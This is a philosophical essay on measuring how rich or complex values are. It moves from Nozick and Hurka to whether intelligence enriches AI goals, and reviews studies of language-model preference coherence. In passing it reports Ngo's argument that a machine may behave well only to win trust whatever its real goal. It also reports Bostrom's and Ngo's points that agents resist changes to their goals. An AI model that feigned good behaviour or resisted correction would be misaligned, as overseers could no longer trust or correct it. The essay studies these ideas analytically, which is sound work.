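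The elaborate arbitrary valuer's code is consistent, so it has high unity, but a human and a pebble-stacker would disagree about how diverse its rules are. The theory may not settle whether the code is richer than a love of music, because Nozick thought that degrees of organic unity in different realms often can't be compared. The reversed valuer presumably scores the same as the plural valuer on this measure too.

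A more human example is a man who has devoted his life to ruining one family. His ends are:

- to ruin the family
  - to bankrupt the father
    - to buy up his debts
    - to learn his trade and undercut him
  - to turn the children against him
    - to win the son's trust
    - to forge letters to the daughter

The man's hierarchy has the same shape as Ada's, so its dominance is also 10. His ends are at least as varied as hers, and they cover decades if he plans to continue with the grandchildren. They are also tightly connected, since he wouldn't want any of them without the cruelty. His values pass both Nozick's test and Hurka's.

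### Can Nozick and Hurka exclude him?

One reply is that organic unity was never meant to be the only value. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that Nozick allowed for others, such as pleasure, so the family's misery can outweigh the merits of the man's plan. Hurka can agree, since in *Value Theory* (2014) he finds "an immense variety" of plausible intrinsic values and doubts that they all reduce to one. But on this reply the misery makes the plan bad, while its organisation still counts in its favour. The more carefully organised of two equally painful cruelties would then be the better one, though most people would probably call it worse.

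Nozick could also argue that cruelty breaks unity, since he thought that people who celebrate or care for something valuable join themselves to it and that people who disvalue it cut themselves off. Yet the cruel man knows the family's debts, habits and fears better than most of their friends do. We would naturally say that attention joins a friend to the family and cuts the cruel man off from it, but probably because we already think the friend's attention is good and the cruel man's is bad.

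Nozick could avoid that judgement by counting the organic unities that the man destroys. A family is one, and so is a father's plan for his life. Destroying them would then be a loss by Nozick's own standard, without a separate rule against cruelty. But this measures the man's effects on the world, and his values would be as rich as before. He would also be excused if he built something more intricate from what was left, or if he kept the family together but made them miserable.

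According to Nozick, an immoral person is penalised by having a less valuable existence, whether or not he notices: "Not all penalties are felt." If value is mostly organic unity, his life should be less unified than a kinder person's, but it may well be more unified. A generous neighbour who starts ten projects and finishes none, for example, could easily have a less unified life.

Nozick faced a related difficulty. He claimed that people find value alluring, but many people in Nazi Germany were drawn to evil. He attributed this to distorting historical circumstances, and to people who couldn't achieve anything of value themselves and didn't want others to achieve it. He may be right, but he could call the attraction a distortion only because he already knew that what attracted them was evil.

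Hurka has a more direct way to exclude the cruel man. In his encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism*, Hurka (2021) points out that some versions of the theory can treat virtue as an intrinsic good. In his book *The Best Things in Life*, he also argues that a lack of benevolence is bad in itself for the person who lacks it. A reviewer of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions this argument, because even if it may be morally right to feel for people who suffer, it doesn't follow that doing so is in your own interest.

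Even if Hurka is right, benevolence isn't a formal property, so the number, arrangement and extent of a person's ends can't reveal it. We have to add the judgement that wanting others to do well is good and wanting them to suffer is bad, and the measure was meant to make such judgements of worth unnecessary. Only that judgement separates Ada from the cruel man, because their hierarchies still score 10 each.

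## Whether greater intelligence would make values richer

A more intelligent version of the cruel man would have more ends, because he would see more ways to ruin the family. Greater intelligence therefore tends to raise the score on a simple count of dominance. But the extra ends are all means to ruining the family, and it is much less clear how intelligence affects what an agent wants for its own sake.

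### How much a mind can hold

Suppose that an agent runs on a program p, which includes everything in its memory, and that a fixed procedure R can read any agent's utility function off its program. Someone could then compute U by running R on p, so:

K(U) ≤ length(p) + length(R) + c

If p is a million bits long and R is 50,000, the complexity of the agent's utility function is at most about 1,050,000 bits. The agent could have the plural valuer's 5,000-bit rule, but not a random ranking of a million outcomes, which takes 18.5 million bits. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly suggests that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations because they would need too much memory. He adds that an agent may also need enough processing power to make decisions with its motivations.

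The limit depends on using the same procedure, R, for every agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's work gives some reason to doubt that one procedure could work for all of them, and any extra assumptions about a particular agent add to the limit.

A higher limit doesn't mean that larger minds tend to have more complex values, since a program of a trillion bits can still have making paperclips as its only goal. Intelligence can also increase without a longer program. A chess program plays better on a faster computer because it can search more moves ahead, though its code and goal stay the same.

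Effective complexity and sophistication have roughly the same limit, because describing an object's regularities takes no more bits than describing the whole object. The number of values has no such limit, because a short program could treat each size of pebble heap, from one pebble to a million, as a separate good with diminishing returns. Logical depth depends on computing time, so a faster mind could apply deeper values, but it wouldn't necessarily have them.

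### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis implies that a superintelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating digits of π forever.

Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal down. It is less clear for a system that learns from an enormous amount of human writing, since its training data already contains much of the description of human values.

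The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it is compatible with a strong tendency towards richer or simpler values. But Bostrom gives a reason to expect intelligent agents to keep the goals they have. An agent that changes its final goal will probably do less to achieve the old one, so the change is usually a mistake when judged by the goal it has now. For example, a paperclip counter that became more intelligent would be better at keeping itself from developing a love of music.

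One of Bostrom's exceptions favours simplicity. An agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. Suppose a rule takes 1 unit of resources to store and has a one-in-a-million chance of ever making a difference, which would be worth 1,000 units. The expected benefit is 0.001 units, so the agent should delete the rule. If storage took 10,000 times fewer resources, the agent should keep it.

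### The argument that smarter minds have simpler goals

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has set out a more general argument that intelligence makes goals simpler. He describes it as deliberately simplified and doesn't claim to endorse it. It has three premises:

1. More intelligent minds compress what they represent. Intelligence consists largely of finding patterns, and someone who recognizes a cat in a picture doesn't have to remember every dot.
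2. The simplest goals add up the value of many small parts and apply very widely. They need no rules for how the parts interact, and they avoid awkward boundaries. "In this room" is hard to define exactly, because rooms have many borderline cases.
3. As AIs become more intelligent, their goals will converge towards the simplest ones.

The result would be a machine that fills the universe with copies of a tiny pattern that means nothing to people. The machine's K(U) could be as low as the paperclip counter's.

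Ngo argues that rewarding a machine for good behaviour may not prevent this, because a machine that understands its situation may behave well to win people's trust, whatever its ultimate goal. If its behaviour hardly depends on its goal, the pressure towards simplicity in training can change the goal without reducing the machine's rewards.

Ngo's earlier post *Value systematization* describes how complex values could turn into simple ones. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about welfare. People seem less inclined to systematize their preferences outside morality, and rarely want to do so with their taste in food.

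The first premise ignores the work needed to use compressed knowledge. In theory, chemistry follows from particle physics, but deriving every reaction from it would take a chemist far too long. Ngo recognizes this problem and gives the example of a park ranger who learns about evolution. The ranger could now forget many facts about animals and work them out again later, but remembering them is more useful. The theory organizes the ranger's knowledge without reducing it. Ngo therefore suggests a weaker premise, that intelligence makes a mind's representations more systematic, with a few general ideas at the top.

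More intelligent minds also represent things that less intelligent minds don't. A mouse has no concept of calculus to compress. One of Ngo's critics points out that dogs seem to have more complex goals than paramecia, and people more complex goals than dogs. A great mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people can't even understand. These comparisons are probably the best everyday evidence that intelligence makes values richer. But people, dogs and paramecia differ in many ways besides intelligence, and the mathematician may have the same curiosity as a child, applied to harder questions.

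A more basic objection is that a shorter representation can have the same content. Suppose the Pebblesorters, who had judged heaps by memory and argument, discovered that a heap is correct when it contains a prime number of pebbles. They could then store their values in one line, but they would want the same heaps as before. Their K(U) would not change, because it is the length of the shortest program, whether or not anyone has found it.

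Intelligence can therefore lower K(U) only by changing what an agent prefers. Ngo thinks it will, because new knowledge can make an old goal awkward to express. If someone wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round, keeping the goal would mean describing an imaginary flat world with different physics. A new goal like going into space would be much simpler.

Ngo thinks the same can happen when a concept becomes messy but still makes sense. Air is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, so an agent that valued air would have to decide how far those proportions could vary and still count as air. It might avoid this decision by valuing gas in general.

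This is convincing for goals that depend on a mistake, but less so for most of what the plural valuer cares about. For example, friendship didn't become awkward to want when people learned that their friends are made of atoms.

A mind with simple concepts can also care about them in a complicated way. Suppose an AI describes every outcome by 1,000 well-chosen features, and its utility function gives each one an arbitrary weight with three decimal places. Specifying the weights takes about 10,000 bits, even if the features are simple.

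Ngo himself has doubts about whether goals would become so simple. A machine that kept some of its original values would find the goal of making tiny patterns alien, and would have a reason to resist the change. Ngo calls this tendency *conservatism*. He thinks AIs may be more conservative than people, because brains are more limited in size and so need to simplify more.

The simplest goals may not be about tiny patterns. Ngo expects even a superintelligent machine to have concepts at many levels, so "maximize power", and perhaps "maximize human flourishing", could be short when stated in those concepts. The flourishing goal would then have a low K(U | the machine's concepts), but its K(U) could be as high as that of a human being's values, because a program that started from nothing would also have to define flourishing. So even if Ngo is right about how machines represent their goals, it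 doesn't follow that K(U) will be low.

Another participant in the discussion wouldn't be shocked if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than ours. This could happen if training creates preferences much faster than evolution did and many of them survive reflection. It could also happen if random details from an early stage of a machine's reflection become permanent, though those details would raise K(U) only by adding noise.

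### Insight into what is good

Some people expect intelligence to improve values because they believe that there are facts about what is good, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them much as it discovers mathematical facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. This argument has nothing to do with complexity.

Derek Parfit's example of Future-Tuesday-Indifference illustrates how a preference could be a mistake. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Nothing about Tuesdays explains this. If the preference is irrational, a mind that reasoned better might drop it.

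Bostrom replies that the man could still be highly intelligent in the sense that matters for the orthogonality thesis, because he could plan for his terrible Tuesdays with great skill. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be excellent at planning and lack whatever else that understanding requires. Bostrom also points out that an agent's other desires might override what it believes is good. Discovering moral facts and acting on them may therefore take more than skill at planning, though these replies don't rule out that such facts exist.

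If the argument from moral insight is right, the effect of greater intelligence on complexity depends on what the moral facts are. Suppose the best values take 5,000 bits to describe. Adopting them would raise the complexity of a paperclip counter's values from 50 bits to 5,000, but lower that of a random ranker of a million outcomes from 18.5 million bits to 5,000. If Bentham was right that pleasure is the only intrinsic good, the plural valuer's utility function would probably become shorter too.

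An increase in complexity would not show insight either, since the paperclip counter would gain about as many bits by adopting the reversed valuer's preferences. Someone who expects intelligence to improve values needs an argument that intelligent minds recognize what is good.

### Do larger language models have more coherent preferences?

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, provide some evidence about how preferences change with capability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders, and then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is:

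P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

If a model chose at random between the options in every pair, one in four triples would form a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples did. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

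Later work partly supports them. A review called *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that Ren and colleagues, who built on the same method, also found that coherence appeared to increase with scale. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 (1 means no cycles) for choices between investments. However, the models' choices violated another standard condition, that the relative chances of choosing two options shouldn't depend on what else is available. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that examined what models choose to do as well as what they say they prefer, and found only moderate coherence.

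Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?*. They adapted statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list into 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when both are compared with the same statement. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-comparison sequences passed this test, although the models correctly ordered two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time.

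Larger models didn't consistently do better. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores, but the middle version still did best. Reasoning lowered the score of one version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Each point in a sequence summarizes 20 answers, so one changed answer can make the sequence fail the test. But a sequence that doesn't rise at all passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its average choices barely changed from one step to the next. The results are good evidence that utilities fitted to one list of outcomes can fail on slight variations of it, but weaker evidence of how the models rank.

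These rankings also may not show what a model cares about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for a high-utility outcome in 51.2% of cases, which is close to chance. When the researchers urged the models to try hard instead, judges preferred the resulting text in 76.8% of cases. So a model can consistently rank one outcome above another without working harder to bring it about.

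### Coherence and the length of a description

More coherent preferences can have a much shorter description. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. If a model gave a fixed but arbitrary answer for each pair, describing its answers would take 124,750 bits, one for each pair. If its answers followed a strict ranking, about 3,767 bits would be enough, because the ranking determines every answer.

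Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and less prone to cycles in their preferences. Fewer cycles would shorten a description of a model's preferences, but decisiveness could lengthen it. If a small model chooses at random between every pair of options, "50% each time" fully describes its tendencies, and learning a definite ranking would make the description longer. The net effect on description length could therefore go either way.

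Regular trade-offs between quantities can shorten the description of a value system further. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form *a* ln N + *b* to the utility of saving N lives in a country. Where the curve fits well, *a* and *b* replace a separate utility for each value of N. The same analysis implied that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, so a utility function that is simple to describe isn't necessarily morally good.

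Coherence is therefore a poor measure of richness. All five test cases, including the paperclip counter and the random ranker, have perfectly coherent preferences, so checking for cycles in their preferences can't tell them apart.

Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the larger models' rankings aren't random. They used simple formulas to predict utilities from a model's internal activations, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that the rankings depend on how the models represent outcomes. To measure richness, researchers would also need to find how short such a formula could be and whether it must get longer as the number of outcomes grows.

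Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have utilities more similar to one another, and suggested that this is because the models are trained on much of the same text. So if larger models turned out to have richer values, they might only be better at reproducing values that people had written about.

Incoherent preferences can make a model's values look richer. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) studied seven models, each of which compared 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, a model chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random variation around a single ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, as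 if the model picked one of them each time it answered.

The effective number of rankings, calculated with the measure Jost recommends for species, was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on moral dilemmas and 1 for Gemma 4 31B. The first figure is rough because the method was less reliable in tests with five rankings. One strict ranking of 50 items takes about 214 bits to describe and four unrelated ones take about 857, so a model with several rankings could score higher on both description length and diversity.

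In at least some cases, a model's number of effective rankings seems to reflect gaps in its knowledge rather than the richness of its values. One of the four tasks asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a factual question. DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.08 effective rankings on that task and Qwen 2.5 14B had 4.48, probably because they didn't know the answers.
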